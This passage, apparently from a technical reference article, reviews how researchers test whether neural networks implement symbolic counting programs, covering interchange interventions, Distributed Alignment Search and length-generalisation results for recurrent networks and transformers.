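# Testing neural networks for symbolic structure outside their training range

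## What it means for a network to follow a symbolic program, and how to test it

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. No programmer writes the procedure. Instead, a training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights in that arithmetic until the outputs match a set of examples. Cognitive scientists, and more recently researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks), have asked whether such a network follows a rule of the kind a programmer might write or only agrees with the rule on the examples. Within-distribution evaluation, which tests a network on new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples, cannot settle this because both kinds of network pass. An experimenter can learn more by taking the network outside its training range, either by giving it inputs longer or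 larger than any in training or by changing a quantity inside it, such as a running count.

### A program and its look-alikes

A symbolic algorithm is a procedure that applies explicit rules to separate, typed variables, each able to take many values. An ordinary computer program is the standard example. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, use a minimal counting task. The network reads a sequence of items, called tokens, made up of some number of D tokens followed by a T token that marks the end of the row. It must then output one R token for every D, followed by an end token. After D D D T, the right answer is R R R and the end token. The quantities run from 1 to 20, and the training data leave out 4, 9, 14 and 17. The task depends on the number of D tokens, but the input doesn't include that number explicitly, so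 it is a latent state variable.

A programmer would solve this with two variables, a count and a phase. The count starts at zero and goes up by one at each D. When T arrives, the phase flips from "reading" to "responding", and the count then goes down by one at each R until it reaches zero and the program stops. Adding one works the same way whatever the count is, so the program handles 25 or 3,000 D tokens exactly as it handles three.

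A network that answers correctly from 1 to 20 may not implement the two-variable program. It could hold the equivalent of a table, with one stored response per quantity. It could also use a shortcut, meaning a solution that gives right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the general rule. In the plain version of the task, the T token always sits one place after the last D, so a network can get the quantity from T's position without counting. (Grant and colleagues also built versions with filler tokens to be ignored, which break this link.) Or the network could follow a different symbolic program, such as one that goes back over the whole sequence at every step instead of keeping a running total. This program adds 1 for each D, subtracts 1 for each R, and stops when the sum reaches zero. Its outputs match those of the two-variable program on every possible input, so testing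 outputs cannot distinguish the two.

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003) uses four training examples to show that different rules can fit the same data. The inputs are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and the correct output is always a copy of the input. Nearly everyone then answers 1111 for the new input 1111. But the last digit was 0 in every training example, so the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the data just as well, and it gives 1110. Some networks give that answer. Marcus chose copying because every new input requires a new output, so stored answers are useless. He holds that a rule applies to every member of a class, so a table is not a rule, however many rows it has.

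What a network does depends partly on how its input is represented, and Marcus did not conclude that networks cannot follow rules. Suppose a single node carries the whole number, and its connection to the output has a weight of 1.0. That network copies any number, trained or not; with a weight of 2.0 it doubles any number. Because its output is always a fixed multiple of its input, it must generalise, and it could never learn an arbitrary mapping such as a telephone directory. A network with one node per digit can also copy, but each digit has its own connections. If the fourth digit was always 0 in training, those connections were never trained to copy a 1. Such a network may or may not implement a rule, and one has to examine it after training to find out.

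### The dispute over systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks. Their best-known argument concerns systematicity. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example, that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". One would expect this if thoughts have parts that can be rearranged. The corresponding property in a network is systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations or new values of familiar parts correctly, as a general rule would.

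Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, tied this to the operations a mind performs. A classical symbol machine derives "Mary went to the store" from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" because any sentence of the form "P and Q" yields Q, whatever P and Q are. A connectionist network, they argued, makes the same step only because of the statistics of its training. They also rejected one obvious fix, which is to label each word with its role, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set John-actor, loves, Mary-patient. If "Bill hates Sally" is added to the same set, the set no longer shows who loves whom. More specific labels, such as one for the actor who loves Mary, remove the ambiguity, but the number of labels soon approaches the number of sentences in the language.

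They did allow that a network could implement a Turing machine, the textbook model of a general computer, and so have all the required structure. In that case, though, the explanation would lie in the symbols, and the network would be the hardware that runs them. Marcus (2003) takes a related position in *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of the same book, but splits symbol-manipulation into three hypotheses that can be true or false independently. Counting experiments bear on the first, which is that the mind represents abstract relationships between variables.

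Paul Smolensky addressed the labelling problem with tensor product representations. Each element (a filler, such as "dogs") has a vector, and so does each position (a role, such as "subject"). The product of the two vectors encodes the pair, and the sum of these products encodes the sentence. "Dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" therefore get different codes that share the same vector for "dogs", so the network doesn't need a separate label for every combination. On the philosophical question, Smolensky took a middle view he called limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately. James McClelland and other founders of connectionism disagreed more strongly with Fodor and Pylyshyn. They saw symbolic theories as rough descriptions of what a network does, "occasionally useful but often misleading", which a finished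 science could drop.

The parties have since moved closer but still disagree. Griffiths and colleagues hold that language models now show most of the behaviour once taken as evidence that the mind uses symbols. They cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a syntactic structure not found in any training sentence. In their view, symbols are still useful because a symbolic system can describe the problem a mind or network has to solve (the vision scientist David Marr's computational level) without describing the steps it takes to solve it (his algorithmic level). They also note that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems produced, such as computer code and mathematics. They argue that researchers will need new kinds of evidence to show symbols at the algorithmic level, including evidence about the mechanism.

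Lampinen's essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* is closer to McClelland's view. On this view, symbol systems are external tools, like written equations, which people learn to use with effort and internalise imperfectly. Lampinen points out that adults who learn something new in an experiment may agree with the systematic answer only 70 to 90% of the time. If that is right, perfect rule-following is a strange standard for a network, at least for people interested in human minds. An engineer who wants to know whether a counter will still work at 25 has less reason to relax that standard.

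On the other side, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, defend limitivism with experiments in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They edited the internal vectors of GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, as if they were tensor products of fillers and roles. The model's output changed in the predicted way 90.3% of the time on average across 31 types of edit. They interpret the successes as a sign that the model relies on symbolic structure, and the failures as a sign that this structure is only approximate. The first conclusion seems well supported. The second is less certain, since some of the failures may come from errors in the analysis rather than imperfections in the model's symbol system, and we can't tell from the score alone how many come from each.

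Researchers' work doesn't always fit their labels. McClelland, for example, also co-wrote the counting study, which reports number variables that are "symbol-like" but graded.

### From reading a variable to changing it

The oldest way to look for a variable inside a network is to train a probe, a small model that reads the variable off the network's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). To probe for the count, an experimenter records the activations after each D and fits, say, a linear equation that predicts how many D tokens have appeared so far. If the probe succeeds on new sequences, the activations contain the count, but the network's later computations may not use it, just as a car's odometer records distance without affecting the engine.

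Testing whether a network uses a quantity requires changing that quantity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention as fixing the value of chosen variables while leaving every other equation in the system unchanged. In a network, it is hard to choose the new value because nobody knows beforehand which numbers represent "five". An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the value from another run. The experimenter runs the network on one input (the source), copies part of its internal state, and substitutes it for the same part during a run on another input (the target, or base). The experimenter also makes the same exchange in the symbolic algorithm, where the result is easy to work out. If the network's output matches the algorithm's, the copied part has behaved like the variable exchanged in the algorithm.

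Single neurons are often the wrong part to copy, although they are a natural first guess. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes "and" on two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so it should output true only for (1, 1). It rotates the input vector by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden units, and outputs true if those values add up to more than 1.8. For (1, 1), the hidden values are about 0.60 and 1.28, which total 1.88, so the output is true. The other three inputs give totals below 1.8, so the network is right on all four.

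Suppose the target is (0, 1), with hidden values of about −0.34 and 0.94, and we replace its first hidden value with the one from (1, 1), about 0.60. If the first hidden unit stood for the first input, the network should act as though it had received (1, 1) and output true. Instead, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output is false, so the network fails the test even though its behaviour is perfect. Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees before the exchange makes their coordinates exactly equal to the inputs. If we then replace the target's first coordinate with the one from (1, 1) and rotate forward again, the output is true. The network therefore does represent both input variables, but each is spread over both hidden units.

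In a real network nobody knows the angle, and there are hundreds of dimensions. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation. It leaves the network's weights frozen, performs many swaps, compares the outputs with those that the symbolic algorithm predicts, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring them together. If $h_{\text{target}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the internal state vectors of the two runs, the new state is

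$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I - M)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + M\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the learned rotation, $M$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the rotated dimensions assigned to the variable, and $I$ is the identity matrix, so $I - M$ selects all the other dimensions. The formula rotates both states, replaces the target's values in the selected dimensions with the source's, and rotates the result back.

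In the counting task, for example, the target run has just read its third D and the source run its fifth. The experimenter replaces the target's count with the source's and lets the target run continue to the T token. The two-variable program now has a count of five, so it predicts five R tokens and then the end token, even though the target run contained only three D tokens.

Copying the whole state vector in this example would not show whether the network has a separate count. A recurrent network carries all its information from one step to the next in that vector, so the target run would continue exactly as the source run and also produce five R tokens. A better source would be a run that read seven D tokens and has already output two R tokens. Its count is also five, but its phase is "responding". If only the count is copied, then under the program the target run should keep waiting for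 T and then produce five R tokens. If the phase is copied too, the network should act as though it were already partway through a response. Grant and colleagues choose the moments in the two runs independently, among both D and R positions, so their swaps include mixed cases like this one.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network does what the symbolic algorithm predicts. In the counting task, an intervention succeeds only if every R token and the end token are right, so producing six R tokens instead of five counts as a failure. Neurons that correlate strongly with a variable can still have a low IIA. In one small recurrent network, Grant and colleagues found two neurons whose activity closely followed the count, but interchange interventions on those two gave an IIA of only 0.399. This result shows that the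 two neurons are not enough to carry the count. The network may still use a count that is spread over other neurons too.

An IIA measures how well a network matches one particular algorithm, so it is most informative when compared with the scores of rival algorithms. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on two pairs of objects, where the correct answer is true if the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One program for this task computes two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal". Another stores the identity of the first object and does the rest of the computation in the last step. For the two equality variables, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. For the stored identity, DAS got no higher than 0.55, where chance is about 0.5. This is good evidence against the second program, and no test on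 outputs could have provided it because both programs solve the task perfectly.

High IIA scores still need careful interpretation. In the same work, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another had an IIA of 1.00 for a variable meaning "this word entails that word", as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search showed that the representation identified with this variable could be split almost perfectly into two parts, which encoded the identities of the two words. The model had represented the words themselves, and later layers still had to compute whether one entailed the other.

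The rotation in DAS is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The restriction to simple maps matters because any network can match any algorithm if arbitrary maps are allowed, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

### Three ways of leaving the training range

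The counting experiment can go outside its training range in the input, the network's internal state, or the fitting of the alignment map. Papers often use one phrase, such as "out of distribution", for all three. This reference introduces the distinction because a network can pass a test in one of these places and fail in another.

The simplest case is an out-of-range input, such as 25 D tokens after training on 1 to 20. The experimenter changes only the input, so the network reaches every internal state by itself. Correct performance on sequences longer than any in training is called length generalisation. The held-out quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 are a weaker test because, although they are new to the network, they have trained neighbours on both sides. Following Marcus, *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) calls a prediction between training points interpolation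 and one outside them extrapolation. A network that only blends its responses to 8 and 10 might do well enough on 9, but it can't handle 25 the same way because it has no trained response to a larger quantity.

Success at 25 rules out a table with 20 rows. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have no counter, or it may have one that accumulates a little error at each step and is too inaccurate by the twenty-fifth. Griffiths and colleagues note that people also lose track of deeply nested sentences, and that linguists have attributed this to limited memory rather than a missing rule.

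An experimenter can also take a network outside what it encountered in training by editing its internal state. One way is to give a variable a value that it never took in training, such as a count of 25 in a run that has read only three D tokens. A less obvious way is to combine familiar values that never occur together. Suppose the network tracks both how many tokens it has read and how many of them were D. In the plain task, those two numbers rise together as the network reads. If the experimenter inserts a D count of twelve after only three tokens, the network is in a state that no input could produce. This is an off-distribution state, an internal activation pattern that the network does not produce on natural inputs. Researchers disagree about how much a network's behaviour in such a state reveals about how it normally works. Even replacing a count of three with five can create an off-distribution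 state, which is easy to miss because both numbers are well inside the training range.

In the third case, the alignment map is tested outside the data used to fit it, but the network may still be within its own training range. An experimenter could fit the rotation on swaps involving counts from 1 to 12, then test it on swaps involving 13 to 20, with the network having trained on all of these counts. If the network encodes numbers in some regular way, for example as steps along a line, a map fitted on the small counts should also work on the large ones. If it stores twenty unrelated patterns, the small counts provide no information about how to map the large ones. Testing on new pairs of runs with the same range of counts is a weaker check that would not distinguish between these two possibilities.

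McCoy and colleagues ran a test of this type with letters in place of counts. They fitted their tensor-product formula to the internal vectors of networks that manipulate lists, but withheld certain pairings, such as the letter C in third position, from the fitting data. The networks' own training did not exclude these pairings. The researchers then tested whether the formula could predict the vectors for lists that contained the withheld pairs. They compared it with a fairly generous baseline, an analysis that knows which letters are in the list and has to guess only the order of those in withheld pairs. If a list of six letters contains three withheld pairs, this guess is right one time in six, and with $n$ withheld pairs the chance is $1/n!$. The formula did much better than that for nearly all the networks. The exceptions were a transformer (the architecture behind current language models)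 trained to interleave letters, and GPT-OSS when it did arithmetic. As a control, the researchers built some networks that combine letters and positions systematically and others that do not, and the formula worked on new pairs only in the systematic ones.

McCoy and colleagues warn against assuming that such networks can themselves handle new combinations, since many experiments have found networks that fail on familiar words in new positions. In one experiment, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build orderly codes only for the combinations in its training data. They compare this to a lookup table of word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, the table would have no orderly vector for it.

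The reverse mismatch is also possible. A network that adds up the whole sequence again at every step could handle 25 D tokens correctly, yet inserting a different count into its latest state would not change its output.

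## Recurrent networks that count past their training range

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested recurrent networks for length generalisation on strings of the form $a^n b^n$, which have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For example, aaabbb is correct and aaabb isn't. Some experimenters train the network to accept or reject whole strings, and others train it to predict the next symbol at every step. In the prediction task, either letter may follow an a, but after the first b the network has to predict b until the counts match and then the end of the string, so a miscount of one is an error.

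Simple recurrent networks, which combine each new symbol with their own previous state, managed such tasks over short ranges. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) describes networks that counted up and down, sometimes storing information as small shifts in the path of the network's state. The harder language $a^n b^n c^n$ needs two counts. Bodén and Wiles trained networks on it with n from 1 to 10, and the best networks reached n = 12, in 8% of trials.

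The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a separate memory cell, did much better. Gers and Schmidhuber reported that it learned both kinds of language in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested LSTMs on $a^n b^n c^n$. Networks trained on n from 1 to 10 were correct up to n = 28 on average and n = 52 at best. Networks trained on n up to 40 were correct at every length tested, up to n = 500.

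The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a slightly simpler relative of the LSTM, and many engineers treat the two as interchangeable. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) compared them on balanced brackets, where the count can rise and fall many times in one string. The networks had three hidden units and trained on strings of 2 to 50 brackets. On new strings of the same lengths, both had a median score of 100% over ten runs. On strings of 52 to 100 brackets, the LSTMs scored 100% in nine runs and 99.98% in the tenth, while the GRUs' median fell to 84.38%. However, many of the long strings probably needed no count larger than those in training, because a hundred brackets can nest at most 50 deep and usually nest much less.

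### Adding and averaging

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain the difference from the update equations. For one memory cell of an LSTM the equation is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the cell's value after symbol t. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to add. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the gates' inputs are large enough to saturate both gates at 1, and the candidate is 1 for an a and −1 for a b. The cell then goes up by one at each a and down by one at each b, whatever its current value, as the programmer's counter does.

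The corresponding equation for a GRU is

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t$$

The two weights add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1. A state that starts in this range therefore never leaves it. A GRU can still count for a while by packing the counts closer together. For example, it could start at 1 and halve its state at every a, reaching 1/1024 after ten. But the formula can't double the state again, so counting down needs a second unit. The gate also has to stay at exactly one half, where it is most sensitive to small changes in its input. Such changes hardly affect an LSTM gate that is counting, because it is at the flat end of its curve.

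Weiss and colleagues then trained both kinds of network, with ten units each, to accept or reject strings with n up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256. The GRU made errors inside its training range, accepting strings with one extra b whenever n was above 38. Both networks had trained until they scored 100% on a held-out development set. The GRU probably passed because the researchers drew the numbers of a's and b's independently when generating incorrect strings, so only about one in a hundred would have had exactly one extra b. On a test set of near misses, with each count off by at most two and n up to 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

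The additive update also seems to make counting easy for an LSTM to learn. In *What they do when in doubt* (2020), LSTM-based networks learned to count perfectly from a single training example. So when an LSTM extrapolates, it is partly because of its architecture, much as with Marcus's single node that copies any number.

### A counter that leaks

A forget gate of 0.99 looks close enough to 1. The cell then follows $c_t = 0.99\,c_{t-1} + 1$, and after n increments from zero its value is

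$$c_n = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{\,n-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^n}{0.01}$$

Ten increments give 9.56 and eleven give 10.47, both of which round to 10. A network that reads its count by rounding would be right on every quantity from 1 to 10 and wrong on 11. A hundred increments give 63.4, and the value never exceeds 100, however long the string is.

Training on longer strings doesn't necessarily remove the leak, because the rest of the network can adjust to it. Fifty increments give 39.5, and a readout can learn to map 39.5 to 50. The steps between neighbouring counts shrink, but up to a count of 100 they are still at least a third of their original size. Such a network could score 100% on all its training lengths. Accuracy on lengths covered in training therefore can't distinguish an exact counter from an approximate one.

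Unequal steps are another source of error. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by only 0.98 for each b. After a hundred of each, the cell is left with a remainder of 1, and it would take about one more b to bring it to zero. Their LSTM failed in this way. Beyond n = 256, it rejected correct strings and accepted those with one extra b. A plot of its cells on a misclassified string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's still showed a clear count up and back down, so the network was counting, but inaccurately.

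### Whether training finds the exact weights

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, derive the conditions for exact counting in the smallest possible network, a single linear cell. The cell multiplies its old value by U, then adds a for an opening bracket or b for a closing one. It counts correctly if its final value is zero exactly when the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order. They prove that this happens if and only if U = 1, so the count does not leak, and a/b = −1, so the two brackets change the count by equal and opposite amounts.

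Four short strings are enough to show that the conditions are necessary. For "()" to end at zero, b + Ua must be 0. The strings "(())" and "()()" must both end at zero too, which gives

$$b + Ub + U^2a + U^3a = b + Ua + U^2b + U^3a$$

Cancelling the common terms and dividing by U leaves b − a = U(b − a). So either U = 1, which gives a = −b, or a = b. If a = b, the string "()" forces U to be −1, and then "((" would also end at zero, even though it is unbalanced.

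The researchers next trained these cells on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets to determine whether the opening brackets outnumbered the closing ones. The version without bias terms scored 100% in training in every run. After training on strings of 8, it averaged 96.9% on strings of 20 and 92.7% on strings of 50, with individual runs as low as 78.7%. Longer training strings brought U and a/b closer to their exact values, but the networks generally didn't reach them.

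In this task a/b tended to settle above −1, so a closing bracket changed the cell's value more than an opening one did. The labels may explain this bias. A balanced string is labelled "not more opening brackets", but an exact counter ends at zero, on the boundary between the two answers. Slightly overcounting closing brackets puts the balanced string on the correct side. The bias disappeared when the researchers gave balanced strings their own class.

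In her doctoral thesis, *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) started some networks with weights that count exactly and found that training moved them away from those weights. For networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the weights with the lowest loss were not those of the exact counter. This is strong evidence against assuming that a network with a perfect training score has found the rule, at least for networks and losses of this kind.

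LSTM gates are also hard to saturate. A gate with an input of 4.6 has a value of 0.99, but in the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, it rounds to exactly 1 only when the input passes about 17. The curve between those points is nearly flat, so gradient descent makes only small updates. In earlier experiments, El-Naggar and colleagues found that almost all their LSTMs and ReLU networks failed on strings of length 1,000.

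A different training algorithm can get much closer. Gers and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which uses information from all the earlier data in each weight update. With the same training strings, n from 1 to 10, the average reach rose from 28 to 434 with one filter setting, and one network trained with another setting handled every n up to 10,000. Some runs never learned the task, but how far a network can count evidently depends on the optimiser as well as on the architecture and the data.

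### Finite precision and tasks with few states

The number format limits counting even when the weights are perfect. A 32-bit floating-point cell that adds exactly 1 stops at 16,777,216, because the next whole number rounds back down to it. An ordinary program using the same format would stop there too, so this failure wouldn't count against the rule. Networks that squash their state into a fixed range have a tighter limit. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) contains a proof that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the same languages as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and so can't recognise $a^n b^n$ for every n.

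A network may generalise without limit on tasks that need only a few states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) study streaming parity, in which the network reports after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Recurrent networks can learn this task from short sequences and then perform it indefinitely. A network can keep parity's two states far apart and pull its activity back towards the nearer one at every step, so small errors don't build up. It can't keep the values of a running count safely apart if it has to fit an unlimited number of them into a bounded range.

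More training can also replace a solution that works only on familiar lengths with one that generalises. *Divergent Internal Dynamics for Identical Behavior*, a conference abstract, describes a recurrent network working through blocks of ten trials. After training on three to five blocks, the network did the task but failed on longer sequences, and its internal activity was chaotic. At around ten blocks, it generalised to any number of blocks. Its activity had become periodic, repeating every ten trials, so this network too used a finite set of states.

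### Short extensions

Many successes in the literature involve only a small step outside the training range. *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* describes networks that add by counting on from a starting value, with each running total fed back in. The networks were trained on counts up to 5 and succeeded on counts up to 9, which a table with five rows couldn't do. But the leaky counter with a gate of 0.99 also gets 9 right, so the result is compatible with a smooth approximation that would fail at slightly higher counts. The internal analysis also suggests an approximation, since generalisation was best when activity stayed in regions that were visited during training and where the network behaved linearly.

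Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*, trained a network to pick out N objects from a row of 40 positions and then stop. Trained on N from 1 to 10, it largely succeeded on 11 to 15, while LSTM and transformer baselines did not extrapolate. Their network had an external memory, which it searched by comparing the current number with earlier ones, and a separate counting module that they had pretrained to recite the numbers from 1 to 15.

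So the numbers 11 to 15 were new to the object-picking task but not to the counting module. The network extended the rule "stop when the current number matches the requested one" to these numbers. A simplified version that received only the similarity between the two numbers did even better, which suggests that success depended mostly on the comparison. This is real but narrow systematic generalisation, and it stops at 15 because the list of numbers ends there.

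### Transformers

A transformer processes all the symbols in parallel, layer by layer, and carries no state from one symbol to the next. Its attention operation takes weighted averages over the symbols. If a third of the symbols so far are a's, averaging gives 1/3 whether there have been 3 symbols or 300, so the network has to recover the count by other means. Most transformers receive a positional embedding, a code for each symbol's place in the sequence, which can help with this.

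Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on strings of up to 50 a's and tested them on 51 to 100. The network outputs the running count after each a, so one that has never output "51" may fail for that reason alone. Also training the models to recite the number list didn't help, and the transformers scored 0% on the larger counts. Chang and Bisk therefore began each string with a starting number, so after 45 the network should output 46, 47 and so on. Training then covers every number word up to 100, but no training string has more than 50 a's. In a second task, the count restarts after every ten a's, so the task needs only ten states.

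| Network, four layers | Counting on, 51–100 a's | Counting modulo 10, 51–100 a's |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba | 97.5% | 16.6% |
| RWKV-v6 | 93.8% | 12.8% |
| Transformer, rotary positions | 98.9% | 11.8% |
| Transformer, one-number positions | 83.8% | 12.1% |
| Transformer, learned positions | 51.9% | 100% |
| Transformer, sine-wave positions | 48.6% | 100% |
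| Transformer, no positions | 46.1% | 11.8% |

No transformer did well on both tasks. S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent designs that give up some flexibility in how the state changes so that they can train in parallel. Chang and Bisk suspect that this loss of flexibility is why Mamba and RWKV did worse than the older networks.

These scores are upper bounds. Each is the best of five runs, taken at the best point in training, and it averages over positions instead of requiring the whole string to be right. On the counting-on task, the median run for the transformer with one-number positions reached only 30.7%. The generous scoring may also explain why simple recurrent networks scored perfectly here, while Suzgun and colleagues, using three units and whole-string scoring, found a median of 7.19% on long brackets. Weiss and colleagues had acknowledged that a squashed state can be tuned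 to count over a limited range, and twice the training length could fall within that range.

The rotary transformer's 98.9% is the most impressive transformer result on counting on, but the same design failed when Chang and Bisk made the test strings four times as long as the training strings. They also knew of no general method by which a transformer could solve this task. The rotary transformer's success up to 100 looks more like an approximation that works somewhat past its training range than a counter, though output scores can't rule out a counter that drifts. To decide between the two, researchers would have to change the count inside the network directly, as Grant and colleagues did.

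## Number variables in networks trained to match quantities

Grant and colleagues intervened on the count in GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers trained on the matching task described earlier, in which the network produces one response token for each item in a row and then an end token. Psychologists have used a version of this task to study people whose language has no exact number words, and the range of 1 to 20 comes from one of those experiments. The training data never label a quantity with a number, so if a network forms a number variable, it does so only from examples of rows that match.

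### The task and its variants

The plain version of the task uses a single item token, D, while the Multi-Object version draws each item at random from three tokens. The response token is always R, so a network can't simply copy its input. It can't memorise the rows either, because a row of 20 items has $3^{20}$ possible forms, about 3.5 billion. The Same-Object version uses one token, C, for both items and responses, so a trial with two items reads C C T C C and then the end token.

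In the Variable-Length versions, each token in the row has a 0.2 probability of being a filler that doesn't count toward the quantity, so a network can't infer the quantity from T's position.

Grant and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, most with a 128-unit hidden state. For the main analyses, they kept only networks that got at least 99% of trials right across the sixteen trained quantities and the four held-out ones (4, 9, 14 and 17).

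### Three programs with the same outputs

They compared the networks with three symbolic algorithms. The Up-Down program is the two-variable one from the earlier example, with a Count and a Phase. The Up-Up program counts up the items in a Demo Count and the responses in a separate Resp Count, and stops when the two are equal. The Context Distributed program adds up the whole sequence again at every step, with +1 for each item and −1 for each response.

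Interventions can distinguish Up-Down from Up-Up even though their outputs match. Suppose one run has gone through D D D T R R and another through D D T R. Under Up-Down, both are in the same state, with a Count of 1 in the responding phase. Under Up-Up, the Demo Count and Resp Count are 3 and 2 in the first run and 2 and 1 in the second. If we set the Demo Count to 5 in both, the Up-Up program should produce three more responses in the first run and four in the second. A network that stores only the difference between items and responses can't produce both results, because its state is identical in the two runs.

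### The recurrent networks

The table gives the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each variable, with the usual DAS rotation and with a more flexible linear map.

| Task | Network | Map | Up-Down: Count | Up-Down: Phase | Up-Up: Demo Count | Up-Up: Resp Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Object | GRU | Rotation | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.481 | 0.417 |
| Multi-Object | LSTM | Rotation | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
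| Same-Object | GRU | Rotation | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.402 |
| Same-Object | LSTM | Rotation | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.801 |
| Multi-Object | GRU | Linear | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| Multi-Object | LSTM | Linear | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Same-Object | GRU | Linear | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| Same-Object | LSTM | Linear | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.970 |

On the Multi-Object task, a rotation clearly favours the Up-Down program in both kinds of network. Grant, Wu and colleagues got a similar result in an earlier experiment with 20-unit GRUs (*Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks that Count*, 2024). The two Up-Down variables scored 0.94 and 0.91, against 0.40 and 0.35 for the two Up-Up counts. They validated the rotation on rows of 4, 9, 14 and 17 items, lengths that were new to both the alignment map and the network.

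A plot of the two main directions of variation in one Multi-Object GRU's state also looks like Up-Down. The state moves along a line as the network reads, one step per item. At T it jumps sideways, then moves back along a parallel line as the network responds.

The networks encode the count as a direction in the state, spread over many neurons. In a 20-unit LSTM, swapping two neurons that correlated with the count gave an IIA of 0.399, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as always being one response too many. In an LSTM of the same size, swapping one direction found by the linear map transferred the count correctly 82.6% of the time.

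A failed swap can mean that the swapped part doesn't carry the count, or that inserting activity from another run disrupts the network. Swapping in activity from a run with the same count would help separate these explanations, since it should change nothing unless the insertion itself is disruptive. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) uses this control on text-to-speech models asked to repeat a word a set number of times. In one model, activity from a run with the same count shifted the output about as much as activity from a run with a different count (medians of 0.246 and 0.217), so the swap gave no evidence about the count. The same control would make the 0.399 easier to interpret.

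The number variable appears early in training. Task accuracy and the IIA for the Count start to rise at about the same time and level off together. In the 2024 experiment, the IIA rose slightly before accuracy did. If the networks first learned a lookup table with a separate answer for each quantity and merged these answers later, we would expect the IIA to lag behind accuracy. The training curves are therefore evidence against an early lookup table, although they don't rule out one that lasts only briefly.

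Wider networks tend to have a higher IIA, even though narrower ones also solve the task. Grant and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the directions for the count and the phase are more likely to be at right angles in a larger space, which a rotation requires. Width can't be essential, because the 20-unit GRUs from 2024 scored about as well as the 128-unit ones.

### Graded counts

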